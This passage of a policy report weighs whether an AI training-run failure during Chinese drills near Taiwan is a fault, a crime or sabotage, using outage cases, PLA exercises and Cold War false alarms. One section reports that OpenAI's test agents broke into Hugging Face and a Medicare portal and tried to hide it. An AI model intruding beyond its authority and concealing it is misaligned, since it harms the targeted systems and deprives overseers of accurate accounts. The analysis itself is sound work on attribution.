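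Whole data centers fail much less often than training runs. Uptime Institute (2026), a research and advisory body for data-center operators, finds that outages per site have fallen for five years in a row. Power problems remain the leading cause of damaging outages, and about one operator in ten describes its latest outage as serious or severe.

An ordinary software fault can cause a severe outage. On the night of October 19, 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, disrupted services that many other companies depended on. Two copies of an automatic program were updating the internet addresses of an important database service. The slower copy replaced a new list of addresses with an old one. The faster copy then deleted the old list because it was out of date, which left the service with no addresses. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption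 in the Northern Virginia* shows that engineers identified the problem within 50 minutes, but the disruption lasted about fourteen and a half hours. Servers that were already running kept working, but for hours customers had trouble starting new ones.

A month later, engineers at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, did suspect an attack. The company's network began to fail on November 18 because a database change had doubled the size of a file, which the network's software could not then handle. Cloudflare's public status page, which ran on separate systems, also went down by coincidence. According to the company's own account, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, this led some of the engineers to think that an attacker was targeting both. They made this mistake even though they were specialists with full access to their own records, and officials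 in Washington would have much less information.

South Korea's case took longer to investigate. On the evening of September 26, 2025, a fire at a government data center in Daejeon hit 96 core systems and disrupted 647 services, according to BEST Magazine's *South Korea data centre fire halts 647 government services*. Two days later, officials still did not know what had caused the first spark (Dawn, 2025). Police brought in 20 forensic investigators and sent six suspect batteries to a national laboratory. On October 2, they raided the agency that ran the site and three companies connected with its backup power supply. Lee (2025), in *Police raid NIRS offices over South Korea data centre fire*, reported that the inquiry centered on professional negligence.

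The fire began with a lithium-ion battery while contractors were moving aging batteries away from the servers as a precaution, according to Uptime Institute's *South Korea data center fire sparks a stark reminder* (2025). South Korea has a hostile neighbor with a long record of cyberattacks against it, so sabotage was conceivable. But investigators could examine the burned batteries and question the workers, and within a week they had a convincing line of inquiry. A training run that produces bad numbers doesn't leave evidence as solid as this.

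### The strikes on Gulf data centers in 2026

Military attacks have damaged data centers. On March 1, 2026, the day after the United States and Israel started a war with Iran, drones hit three AWS sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. According to Uptime Institute, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*, this was the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud companies.

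It was clear without forensic work that these were attacks. AWS soon announced that drones had directly hit two sites in the Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged its Bahrain site. NDTV's *Drone Strikes On Middle East Data Centres Signal Pivot In Next-Gen Warfare* noted that AWS did not say whose drones they were. Iran was the obvious suspect, but Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026) could not confirm whether it had targeted AWS deliberately. Iran's Revolutionary Guards then said they had targeted the Bahrain site because it handled work for the US military. AWS declined to comment on that claim.

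So the cause was clear almost immediately, observers could safely infer the culprit from the war, and the attacker stated its own motive. Such statements need care, because a government at war has reasons to exaggerate its successes. The Guards claimed to have aimed at the only one of the three sites that AWS did not describe as directly struck. In July, Iran said it had destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026).

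Fires broke out after the strikes, the authorities cut the power, and the water used on the fires ruined more equipment. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* reported that a site in Abu Dhabi and the one in Bahrain were still mostly offline more than six months later. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) adds that some customers lost data permanently. These were ordinary cloud facilities. AI data centers tend to be far larger, which makes them easier to hit.

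In the Taiwan hypothetical, someone at the American site could rule out an attack of this kind by walking around the building. Covert sabotage would still be possible, and ruling it out takes much longer.

### What an hour, a day and a week can show

These cases suggest a realistic timetable for an investigation.

| Time | What investigators examine | What they may be able to tell leaders |
|---|---|---|
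| First hour | Power, cooling and network alarms; signs of fire or forced entry; recent code changes and maintenance; reports from other sites | Whether anyone has physically attacked the building, and roughly where the failure began |
| First day | Repeats of the failed calculation on other machines; differences between the running software and the approved version; records of who logged in and what any AI agents were doing | Whether the problem follows a machine or the code, and whether anyone had access without permission |
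| First week, often longer | Damaged parts; traces in other companies' networks; similarities to earlier intrusions; intelligence about foreign governments | Who was probably responsible, and occasionally who gave the order |

The diagnosis times above apply only if investigators have good records, and engineers' usual priorities work against keeping them. An idle cluster is very expensive, so engineers normally try to get it running again quickly. Wan and colleagues write that ByteDance's system prioritizes isolating suspect machines quickly over finding the exact cause, and will remove healthy machines along with the broken one if that saves time. This is sensible on an ordinary day, but in a crisis a restart could erase evidence that the government badly needs. The company should save its records and set the suspect machines aside before it tries again, which might delay training by an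 hour or two.

Four explanations will probably be on the table, and few findings point to only one of them.

| Explanation | What would support it | Why it might still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | The error follows one machine, or returns whenever engineers run the same code; a repair ends it | Someone could have planted the defect |
| Crime | The company receives a ransom demand, or stolen data appears for sale | A government may hire criminals or imitate them |
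| State sabotage | The intrusion resembles earlier state operations, nobody tries to profit, and intelligence reveals an order | Other groups can copy a state's tools, and the order may never come to light |
| AI system acting outside its instructions | The developer's records place its own agents at the scene, doing things that nobody asked for | A person may have directed the agents, or the records may be false or incomplete |

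An intruder found in the company's network may have nothing to do with the failure, because spies and criminals try to get into AI laboratories all the time. To blame the intruder, investigators would have to show that the intruder reached the training system and changed something before it failed. Finding no trace of an intruder does not prove that there was none, but it is stronger evidence if the company keeps detailed records where an intruder could not alter them.

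The best single test is often to try to reproduce the failure under controlled conditions. If the same code fails on clean machines, investigators can look for the line responsible and find out who wrote it. If it fails only on one GPU, and that GPU has been getting worse for weeks, sabotage becomes much less likely. Zheng and colleagues found that about 40 percent of the silent-corruption cases they tracked appeared around a year after the GPU went into service, so a sudden fault is not suspicious just because the machine had worked reliably for a long time.

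### How long attribution took in 2026

Until two incidents in the summer of 2026, officials investigating an intrusion could assume that a person was behind it. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an American company whose website developers use to share AI models. VOA reports that Australia later blamed an OpenAI agent for a breach of a government health data portal, which had taken place in June and involved Medicare, the country's public health insurance system.

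| Incident | When it happened | When the culprit became known | Culprit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes on AWS sites in the Gulf | March 1 | Within days, through Iran's own claim | Iran |
| Access to an Australian Medicare portal | June | Publicly, after the Hugging Face reports of late August | An OpenAI agent |
| Intrusion at Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20, about a week later | OpenAI's agents |

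Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI worked out on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, did not publish its outside account until August 26, more than six weeks after the intrusion began. It concluded that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

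For four days, the public knew that someone had broken into an important American AI company but did not know who. If the PLA had been exercising around Taiwan that week, people could easily have blamed China, and they would have been wrong. The evidence that could correct the mistake was in the records of another American company, which first had to realize that it should check them. The agents had also tried to conceal what they had done. A government facing a similar intrusion should ask the leading AI laboratories on the first day to check their own systems, before comparing the evidence with past Chinese operations. Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise faced much the same puzzle.

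The Australian delay is harder to interpret. At least two months seem to have passed between the access and the public statement, but officials or OpenAI may have known the answer well before they announced it. This difference would matter in a crisis because Beijing would hear only the public statement.

### Three false alarms

Accidental failures can also happen at tense moments. On November 24, 1961, less than a month after American and Soviet tanks had faced each other in Berlin, the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled America's nuclear bombers, lost contact with the country's air-defense headquarters and with the missile-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. SAC believed that the several lines were independent of each other, so it appeared that either the Soviet Union had attacked or all of the lines had failed at once by chance, which seemed hardly possible.

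When its lines to Thule went dead, the US Strategic Air Command ordered its bomber crews to prepare for takeoff. A B-52 already flying near Thule then reported by radio that the base was still there. Alan Phillips's *20 Mishaps That Might Have Started Accidental Nuclear War* (1998) explains that all the lines ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated. The officers had reasoned correctly from the false assumption that the lines were independent. An AI company whose main and backup systems fail together may make the same mistake if it has forgotten that both rely on one power line or one software update.

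On May 23, 1967, during the Middle East crisis that led to the Six-Day War, interference from the sun overwhelmed American missile-warning radars in Alaska, Greenland and England. It looked like Soviet jamming, which commanders could treat as an act of war, and the Air Force began to get more nuclear-armed aircraft ready. Military solar forecasters told the commanders that a huge eruption on the sun could explain the interference, and the aircraft stayed on the ground. *The May 1967 Great Storm and Radio Disruption Event* (2016), by Delores Knipp and colleagues, describes the episode.

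The Air Force had built up its solar forecasting service only during that decade, and a few years earlier there might have been nobody to call. The specialists who knew the innocent explanation were different people from those who watched for Soviet missiles. In an AI crisis, the equivalent specialists would be reliability engineers, most of whom work for private companies, and the White House would benefit from having their contact details beforehand.

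The third case involved a real intrusion. In February 1998 the United States was gathering forces in the Persian Gulf for possible strikes on Iraq, which was obstructing UN weapons inspectors. Early that month, Air Force specialists noticed that someone was breaking into unclassified military computers. Some of the traffic passed through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates. According to Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory* (2016), senior officials feared that Iraq was trying to disrupt the deployment, and the warning reached President Clinton.

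Investigators code-named the case Solar Sunrise. On February 25 the FBI searched the homes of two teenagers in California, and in March Israeli police arrested an 18-year-old who had been guiding them. None of the three was working for Iraq. Officials were right that somebody had attacked American military computers, and the timing made Iraq a reasonable suspect, but they needed about three weeks to learn that their suspicion was mistaken. The computers held information on personnel and supplies, so the danger to the deployment would have seemed real in the meantime.

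### Stuxnet and the broken centrifuges

Engineers can also mistake sabotage for an ordinary fault. Stuxnet was a computer program that damaged the fast-spinning centrifuges used to enrich uranium at Iran's Natanz plant. It changed their speed while the operators' screens showed normal readings. The Iranian engineers saw machines breaking and looked for defective parts or mistakes by their own staff. David Sanger of the *New York Times*, who reported in June 2012 that the United States and Israel were behind the program, wrote that its designers had wanted the Iranians to blame themselves.

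One version of Stuxnet was spreading by June 2009. A security company in Belarus discovered the program a year later, and researchers took several more months to work out its purpose. In November 2010, Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, admitted that hostile software had affected some centrifuges. Sanger's report came three years after the 2009 version. Neither the United States nor Israel has officially accepted responsibility.

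The deception worked partly because the centrifuges often broke on their own. In *Countdown to Zero Day* (2014), the journalist Kim Zetter writes that Iran normally replaced up to 10 percent of its centrifuges each year, or about 800 of the roughly 8,700 installed. When international inspectors reviewed footage from cameras at the plant, they saw workers replacing them far faster. Later estimates ranged from 1,000 to 2,000 in a few months. No single broken centrifuge would have proved anything. The replacement rate was several times higher than normal, but the inspectors had no right to ask Iran why.

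An AI laboratory could look for the same kind of excess in its failure log. If a cluster that normally stops 80 times a day begins to stop 300 times, or a type of fault that used to appear monthly appears daily, the engineers have reason to suspect more than bad luck. A faulty batch of GPUs or a careless software update would still be more likely than sabotage, and worth checking first. A saboteur who kept failures within the usual rate would be much harder to notice, but would also slow the project less.

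## Telling an exercise from preparation for an attack

Military analysts have to explain why the ships are off Taiwan while engineers look for the cause of a failed training run. The analysts can count the ships but cannot see their orders, and a fleet practicing a blockade may look the same on the first day as one imposing it. They therefore compare the deployment with earlier ones and look for preparations that an exercise would not need.

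### The PLA's large exercises since 2022

The PLA announced six large exercises around Taiwan between August 2022 and December 2025. It has also massed ships without announcing anything. The figures below are Taiwanese counts, mostly for the busiest day.

| Date | Name | Announced? | Scale | China's stated reason, and the occasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | None | Yes, two days ahead | 11 ballistic missiles; 68 aircraft, 13 warships | US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan |
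| April 2023 | Joint Sword | Yes, the same morning | 91 aircraft, 12 warships | Warning to "separatists" and foreign forces, after Taiwan's president met Pelosi's successor |
| May 2024 | Joint Sword-2024A | Yes, the same morning | 62 aircraft, 27 naval vessels | "Punishment" for separatism, after Lai Ching-te became president |
| October 2024 | Joint Sword-2024B | Yes, the same morning | 153 aircraft, 14 warships | Warning to separatists, after Lai's National Day speech |
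| December 2024 | None | No | About 90 naval and coast guard ships | None; Lai had just visited Hawaii and Guam |
| April 2025 | Strait Thunder-2025A | Yes, the same morning; named a day later | 76 aircraft, 15 warships | Warning to separatists, after Lai called China a hostile force |
| December 2025 | Justice Mission 2025 | Yes, as it began | 89 aircraft and drones, 18 warships and 14 coast guard ships by the first afternoon | Warning to separatists and "external interference", after a US arms sale |
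| Late October to November 2026 | None | No | More than 100 vessels; 49 aircraft | "Annual" training aimed at no country |

The ship counts are not comparable because most of the earlier ones cover waters close to Taiwan, while the counts of 90 and 100 cover an area from southern Japan to the South China Sea. *共軍30機「環台」侵擾 2無人機「穿梭」台日間水道* (吳, 2026) reported that Taiwan's defense ministry counted eight warships and three other official ships around the island in the 24 hours to the morning of November 13, 2026. That same day, two Taiwanese security officials told Reuters that around 70 Chinese vessels were operating within the first island chain, the line of islands that runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines. Both figures may well be right. An official who compared the 14 warships of October 2024 with the 100 vessels of November 2026 would greatly overestimate the growth.

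Between large operations, the PLA regularly runs smaller ones, sending aircraft and ships toward Taiwan together in what it calls joint combat readiness patrols. Connell's *Strait Snapshot, October 2026 Update* (2026) recorded five in October, and Vigil Consilium's unsigned *Taiwan Strait weekly brief* (2026) put the November total at four by the 27th. If an AI training run failed in an ordinary week, the PLA would quite likely be doing something near Taiwan that an alarmed official could connect with the failure.

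### Justice Mission 2025

Justice Mission 2025 began on December 29, eleven days after the United States announced an arms package for Taiwan worth about $11 billion. In November, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, had suggested that Japanese forces might respond to an attack on the island. The PLA's spokesman, Shi Yi, called the exercise "legitimate and necessary" to protect China's sovereignty and unity. The military's statement didn't mention the United States or Japan, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China stages military drills around Taiwan to warn ‘external forces’* (2025), but the command responsible for Taiwan publicly set the goal of deterrence "outside the island chain" for the first time.

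Much of the exercise was practice for a blockade. News Ghana's *China Launches Major Military Drills Around Taiwan* reported that Chinese state television said the forces would practice sealing off the ports of Keelung in the north and Kaohsiung in the south. A PLA poster carried the slogan "Seal the Ports, Cut the Lines". The plans also assigned the Chinese coast guard a cordon across both ends of the Taiwan Strait and around the island's east side.

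The PLA announced that live fire would run from 8:30 a.m. to 6 p.m. on the second day. Taiwan's stock market reached a record high on the first morning, so investors evidently expected the drill to end. A published timetable is a fairly good reason to doubt that an invasion is coming, because telling the defenders when to be ready would hurt an invader. It is a weaker reason to doubt a blockade, which would also begin with a public notice to ships to avoid certain waters. The announcement was also incomplete, since the PLA kept adding zones during the first day and Taiwan's defense ministry found an eighth that China had not announced, according to The Maritime Executive. Taiwanese military analysts told The Irish Times that they feared such exercises were becoming impossible to distinguish from preparations for an invasion.

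### The unannounced drills of November 2026

China did not name its next large deployment or publish a map of it. On October 14, 2026, its defense ministry said that a group of ships led by the aircraft carrier *Liaoning* had left for the western Pacific under the navy's annual training plan. Two weeks later Joseph Wu, who heads the staff of Taiwan's National Security Council, published a map of 53 Chinese vessels, 34 of them warships, between southern Japan and the Philippines. Infobae's *Taipei advierte sobre la presencia de 53 buques militares chinos* (2026) reports that the rest belonged to the coast guard and other government bodies.

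In early November the number passed 100. On November 3 Taiwan reported 49 Chinese military aircraft in 24 hours, the most of any day that year. A week later Taiwan's defense minister, Wellington Koo, said China was conducting "area denial" drills, which are practice for keeping American and other outside forces away from a war over Taiwan. China had not declared any drills, according to the Straits Times article *Taiwan says China is conducting ‘area denial’ drills in Western Pacific*.

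A senior Taiwanese security official, speaking anonymously to Reuters, made the most alarming claims. The official said that the forces had simulated attacks on other militaries and on cities, including Taiwan's, and that the naval deployment was larger than in Justice Mission. A submarine in the Yellow Sea had also fired an intercontinental missile into mainland China. The official called all this "silent intimidation" and compared China to a robber who keeps his gun in a coat pocket so that the bank teller sees it but nobody calls the police.

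Beijing described the carrier's voyage as routine and did not reply to questions about the rest. In May, the Global Times' *Liaoning carrier group’s live-fire training in Western Pacific serve as strong deterrent* had cited Zhang Junshe, a Chinese military commentator, as saying that the carrier's distant training had become routine and that the navy does not always announce it. If so, the silence was normal practice and had no hidden meaning. A foreign intelligence source told Reuters that the silence looked like a deliberate way to apply pressure without a diplomatic backlash, but added that China normally drills late in the year, when the weather is calmer.

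Some of these claims are more reliable than others. The vessel count is fairly strong because Wu published details of the deployments under his own name, although he represents one side of the dispute. The count was also less unusual than it sounded, since Wu had counted more than 100 Chinese vessels in May, in the days after Trump met Xi in Beijing, according to Fox News' *China deployed over 100 vessels near Taiwan* (2026).

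The submarine launch is much less certain. Another anonymous official described launches from waters east of Taiwan, according to UA.News' *Taiwan says China held drills involving more than 100 vessels*, which relayed a *Taipei Times* report. The Yellow Sea is north of Taiwan, so the officials either disagreed or were describing different events. American satellites can detect the heat of a missile launch, so officials in Washington probably know which account is right. Until a submarine-launched missile's course is clear, it could look like the start of a nuclear attack.

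Calling the drills "intimidation" is an interpretation of China's motive, which cannot be confirmed by counting ships. Taiwanese officials pointed out that the drills came shortly before Trump and other leaders were due in Shenzhen for the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. That timing fits a campaign of pressure but fits preparation for an attack poorly, because China would have been starting a war days before hosting the American president.

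In October, a Taiwanese security official usefully told reporters in advance what would change his mind. If the carrier group kept moving north, he said, that would suggest a stronger intention to put pressure on Japan. On November 12, Wu reported that the group was still operating east of the Philippines, although the total number of Chinese vessels had fallen. Vigil Consilium found no boardings, inspections or closed areas in the week to November 28.

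### Signs that separate training from mobilization

Chinese ships near Taiwan may be training, trying to frighten Taiwan into concessions (coercion), about to impose a quarantine, or preparing an invasion. In a quarantine, coast guard or customs officers stop ships bound for Taiwan and describe this as law enforcement. Analysts can rarely tell training from coercion by watching, because the two use the same forces and often happen together. An invasion is easier to recognize because it requires people and supplies that would be wasted on an exercise.

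| Sign | In training or coercion | Before an invasion | When it appears, and how easily China could hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserves | Units bring the soldiers they already have | The PLA recalls reservists and stops discharging soldiers whose service has ended | Weeks or months ahead; hard to hide, because families and employers notice |
| Civilian shipping | Some ferries practice carrying vehicles for a few days | Many ferries and cargo ships leave their commercial routes and stay away | Days or weeks ahead; visible from space, but regular practice makes it look normal |
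| Medical supplies | Field hospitals rehearse | Hospitals clear wards, and the army moves large amounts of blood | Days or weeks ahead, because refrigerated red cells last only about six weeks; fairly easy to hide |
| Stockpiles | Factories fill normal orders | Missile production rises, and the state builds up fuel, food and spare parts | A year or more ahead; hard to hide, but also a sensible precaution against sanctions |
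| Missile dispersal | A few launchers leave their bases and return | Many launchers leave and stay out | Hours or days ahead; a government that fears being attacked does the same |
| Duration | The forces go home on time | They take on fresh supplies and stay | Only after the exercise should have ended |

Early signs of an attack tend to be ambiguous, and some of the clearest leave little time to act. John Culver, a former CIA analyst, was fairly optimistic about early warning in *How We Would Know When China Is Preparing to Invade Taiwan* (2022). He argued that China would start raising missile production at least a year before a planned invasion and would visibly protect its economy from sanctions. He expected the PLA to halt most regular training and repair its equipment some months before the attack. If he is right, a lull in training might be more worrying than frequent exercises.

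China's air force was less active near Taiwan for most of 2026. Taiwan counted 2,335 Chinese military aircraft nearby by early November, almost 49 percent fewer than in the same period of 2025, according to ABC Color's *Taiwán detecta el mayor número de aeronaves de guerra chinas* (2026). But Chinese activity at sea increased in the same months, so a general pause for repairs is an unlikely explanation. An analyst who tracked only aircraft would have thought the pressure on Taiwan was easing.

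Before Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022, several signs together suggested that its exercises were preparation for an attack. A useful early clue came in January, when American officials said that Russia had moved blood supplies toward the border, where its troops were supposedly exercising. A Ukrainian deputy defense minister denied the report. Joint exercises in Belarus were due to end on February 20, four days before the invasion, but that day Belarus announced that they would continue.

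A quarantine would need very little of this preparation, so an official who finds no sign of an invasion has learned almost nothing about whether a quarantine is coming. China could begin one without reservists or field hospitals, by announcing new customs rules for ships sailing to Taiwan and sending the coast guard to enforce them. Focus Taiwan's *China's coast guard aggression poses new regional threat* (2026) reported that Wu accused China in August 2026 of using coast guard and other official ships to threaten Taiwan and the wider region. The best signs of a quarantine would be notices to shipping companies, boardings, and rising insurance prices.

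Frequent exercises shorten the warning Taiwan would have of an attack. They put ships, aircraft and missile units where an attack would need them, which removes days of visible movement. They also make the warning signs look routine. A line of coast guard ships across the strait would once have been startling, but now it could be another rehearsal. The PLA gave two days' notice of its exercises in August 2022 and none in November 2026. If Taiwan goes on full alert every time, it exhausts its crews and spends money on false alarms, but waiting for something unusual may not work either, because so much military activity is now routine.

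On the second day of the imagined drills, Taiwanese officials could give Washington an accurate count of nearby ships and say whether many missile launchers had left their bases and whether the slower preparations had been under way for months. The last of these would be the most informative. They could not yet say whether the exercise would end on time.

### The US assessment of an invasion in 2027

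In its annual threat assessment of March 2026, the U.S. Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2026) judged that Chinese leaders "do not currently plan to execute an invasion of Taiwan in 2027" and have no fixed timeline for unification. It expected Beijing to keep creating the conditions for eventual unification without a war. It added that Chinese officials recognize that a landing would be extremely difficult and carry a high risk of failure, especially if the United States intervened.

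The US intelligence assessment that China was not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027 surprised many readers because American officials had long linked that year to Taiwan. In late 2025, the Pentagon said China was preparing to be able to win a war for the island by 2027, GDN Online reported. The two judgments are compatible, since a government can order its army to be ready by a certain date without planning to use it. China experts quoted by The Washington Times (2026) nevertheless called the intelligence assessment faulty. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman responded that Taiwan was China's internal affair, according to AFP's *China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027, US intel report* (2026).

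In a crisis, the assessment would be a good reason to start by assuming that what looks like an exercise probably is one. But it describes plans as of March 2026, which may have changed since. Its published judgment about 2027 covers only an invasion, so a president could not use it to rule out a blockade or a quarantine. Kowalewski also warns in *Washington's China-Taiwan Annual Threat Assessment* that Beijing may come to see force as necessary even though it would rather avoid it.

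### Israel before the 1973 war

Israeli intelligence had a similar assessment of Egypt in 1973, and had good evidence for it. Egypt wanted to recover the Sinai Peninsula, which Israel had captured in the 1967 war. The analysts had information that Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, would not attack until he had bombers or missiles that could threaten Israel's cities and airfields. He did not yet have enough of them, so the analysts did not expect a war.

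In the spring of 1973, Israel received reports that Egypt would attack in May. The head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, thought war unlikely, but the chief of staff, David Elazar, ordered a long alert that cost roughly 60 million Israeli pounds. No attack came, and Zeira's reputation rose. He may have been right only by luck, since Sadat later said he had considered attacking in May and postponed it.

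On October 1 the Egyptian army began a large exercise near the Suez Canal. It had held such exercises before and had called up and released its reservists about twenty times that year, so another call-up meant little to Israeli analysts. A young intelligence officer, Benjamin Siman-Tov, wrote two memos arguing that this exercise was cover for an attack. His superior did not pass them on. Egypt also announced that it was sending some reservists home.

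On October 4 and 5, the Soviet Union hurriedly flew the families of its advisers out of Egypt and Syria, which an exercise could not explain. The evacuation worried Elazar enough to put the regular army on its highest alert. But military intelligence still considered war improbable, and he did not call up the reserves, which made up most of Israel's army. A well-placed Egyptian source warned of war in the early hours of October 6, and Egypt and Syria attacked that afternoon. More than 2,600 Israeli soldiers died in the war.

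Sadat wanted to cross the canal, hold a strip of land and force a negotiation, not reconquer the whole Sinai militarily. His plan didn't require the weapons that the Israelis thought he was waiting for. The US judgment about Taiwan could be wrong in the same way. Chinese leaders may agree that an invasion would probably fail and still choose something more limited, such as seizing one of the small islands that Taiwan holds near the Chinese coast.

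### What Beijing feared in October 2020

Chinese leaders also have to tell exercises from preparation for an attack, because American forces exercise frequently in the western Pacific. The US intelligence agencies write that Beijing has been "deeply suspicious" of American intentions and has long seen a coordinated effort to contain China. In the autumn of 2020, this suspicion grew into fear of an American attack.

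The United States was about to hold an election, Trump was blaming China for the pandemic, and American forces had been active in the South China Sea. In September, American drone crews had trained off California for operations in the Pacific, wearing a patch that showed a Reaper drone over a red outline of China. In October, Hu Xijin, editor of the *Global Times*, claimed that Trump might use Reapers to attack Chinese-held islands in the South China Sea. A PLA spokesman then publicly raised the reports of a drone attack.

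American intelligence concluded that the Chinese were seriously worried. On October 30 General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng. Milley told senators the following year that he was certain Trump did not intend to attack, and that the secretary of defense had directed him to reassure the Chinese. He said his message was "We are not going to attack you". After Bob Woodward and Robert Costa made the call public in *Peril* (2021), some Republicans accused Milley of going behind the president's back. He replied that other officials had known about the call.

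How close this came to a clash is unclear, because the Chinese side has published little about what its leaders believed. Some officials in Beijing may have exaggerated their alarm to discourage American patrols. But real alarm would have been understandable, because they saw a hostile president, a military exercise with China on its badge, and an election that might reward a show of force. Each had an ordinary explanation, and Milley's call gave the Chinese an assurance about American intentions that they could not have obtained from satellites. They still had to decide whether to believe him, since a general planning a surprise attack would presumably have said the same.

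In the Taiwan hypothetical, American commanders might send bombers to Guam or scatter aircraft among Pacific airfields to protect them from Chinese missiles. These steps would be sensible if Washington suspected sabotage. But analysts in Beijing who knew of no sabotage would find the same steps on their list of warning signs of an attack.

### Able Archer and the Soviet war scare

From November 7 to 11, 1983, NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practiced the procedures for requesting and authorizing the use of nuclear weapons. Relations between the United States and the Soviet Union had been unusually bad that year. In March, Reagan had announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research program to build a shield against nuclear missiles. The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, responded that its real purpose was to leave his country defenseless against an American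 strike. The shield did not exist and might never work, but Soviet leaders had to consider what the United States would do if it worked. In September, a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people. When the exercise began, new American missiles were due in West Germany within weeks.

The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, was already running an operation called RYAN to look for signs of a surprise nuclear attack. It asked its officers abroad to watch for lights burning late in government offices and unusual activity at blood banks. Officers who saw nothing alarming still had a motive to report such signs, because Moscow had asked for them. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, described the operation to British intelligence.

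In a special estimate in May 1984, American intelligence agencies concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent war. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel that reviews intelligence work, disagreed. Its report, *The Soviet "War Scare"*, concluded that the United States might unintentionally have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". The government declassified the report in 2015.

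The board's best evidence was that the Soviet air force had placed some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert during Able Archer, and that crews had reportedly loaded nuclear weapons. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, learned of the unusual activity and advised against raising the American alert in response. The board thought he had made the right decision, but on instinct, without knowing how worried the Soviets might be.

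Simon Miles disputed this account in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), using records from the Soviet Union and its allies. He argued that their intelligence services followed Able Archer closely and recognized it as an exercise. He described RYAN as a warning system still under construction, rather than proof that the leadership expected an attack. Mark Kramer, another Cold War historian, has pointed out that the surviving records of the Politburo, the Soviet leadership's top committee, contain no discussion of Able Archer.

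The two sides disagree partly about how much an alert proves. Aircraft loaded with nuclear weapons are strong evidence that commanders took precautions, but weaker evidence that anyone in Moscow expected an attack, because each alliance often raised its readiness when the other exercised. Miles's records are also limited, because the most sensitive Soviet military files remain closed and an officer who recognized an exercise could still fear that it was cover for a real attack. Some Soviet commanders were probably nervous and took unusual steps, but there is much less support for the popular story that the Soviet leadership came close to launching first.

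Whichever account is right, the Americans who ran Able Archer could not tell how it looked to the Soviets. They knew it was only practice, and many found it hard to imagine that anyone would think otherwise. Chinese commanders who know that their ships will soon go home may find it just as hard to imagine that officials in Taipei and Washington could be expecting an attack.

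## Calculating whether the two events are connected

By the evening of the second day of the imagined drills, officials in Washington have a failure nobody can explain and an exercise that may not end on time. They can use arithmetic to estimate roughly how surprising the coincidence is and to identify which mistakes would distort their judgment most, but not to determine whether the two events are connected, because most of the inputs are guesses.

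### Four explanations for events that coincide

Two events may fall in the same week by chance. They may also have a common cause, one may have provoked the other, or somebody may have planned both.

| Explanation | How it could bring a failed training run and an exercise together | Evidence that would favor it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | The run fails for its own reasons while the PLA follows its own schedule | The fault had been developing for weeks before the exercise |
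| Common cause | Before a summit, China holds drills and the laboratory rushes to finish a model, and the rush causes a fault | Both schedules aim at the same date |
| Provocation | The exercise alarms the laboratory, which installs emergency security updates, and one of them breaks the run | The failure began just after an update |
| Single plan | Officials in Beijing order sabotage to coincide with the exercise | An intruder changed the training system, and intelligence reveals an order |

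An official who asks only whether two events were a coincidence or an attack overlooks two other common possibilities, that one event helped provoke the other or that both had the same cause. The Irish Times reported that after the United States announced its arms package for Taiwan in December 2025, China sanctioned 20 American arms manufacturers and launched the Justice Mission 2025 drills. The arms sale helped provoke the drills, and it was also a common cause of the drills and the sanctions.

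The time of year can also be a common cause. China tends to hold drills late in the year, when the weather is calmer. November 2026 was among the busiest months yet for new AI models, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). If AI companies also tend to release models late in the year, drills and releases will often coincide even when neither China nor the companies considered the other's plans.

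### How often chance alone produces an overlap

Suppose that 12 major outages happen each year at random times, and that the PLA holds three exercises of five days each. These numbers are illustrative. The exercises cover 15 days, so on average 12 × 15/365, or about 0.49, outages will fall within them. If outages happen independently and at a steady average rate, the chance of at least one overlap during the year is:

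1 − exp(−12 × 15/365) ≈ 39%

People also notice events shortly before or after an exercise. If each exercise holds their attention for 14 days, the total is 42 days, and the chance rises to about 75 percent.

Real outage rates give similar answers. Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026) cites a tracker that recorded 62 major outages at four large cloud and network companies between January 2020 and November 10, 2026. Eighteen were in 2026, including two that the tracker attributes to the drone strikes in the Gulf.

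| Outages a year | Where the rate comes from | Chance of an overlap in 15 days | Chance of an overlap in 42 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | The tracker's average since 2020 | 31% | 65% |
| 12 | Illustrative | 39% | 75% |
| 19 | The tracker's 2026 rate, without the drone strikes | 54% | 89% |

AI announcements are even more frequent. The Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026) counted 44 major models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between January 1 and November 18, 2026, or about one a week. At that rate, a five-day exercise has about a 50 percent chance of coinciding with a release. The true chance is probably somewhat lower, because companies respond to each other's releases, which makes the dates cluster. Puzzling training failures may be about as frequent at a single laboratory, if Meta's rate of about one every five days is typical.

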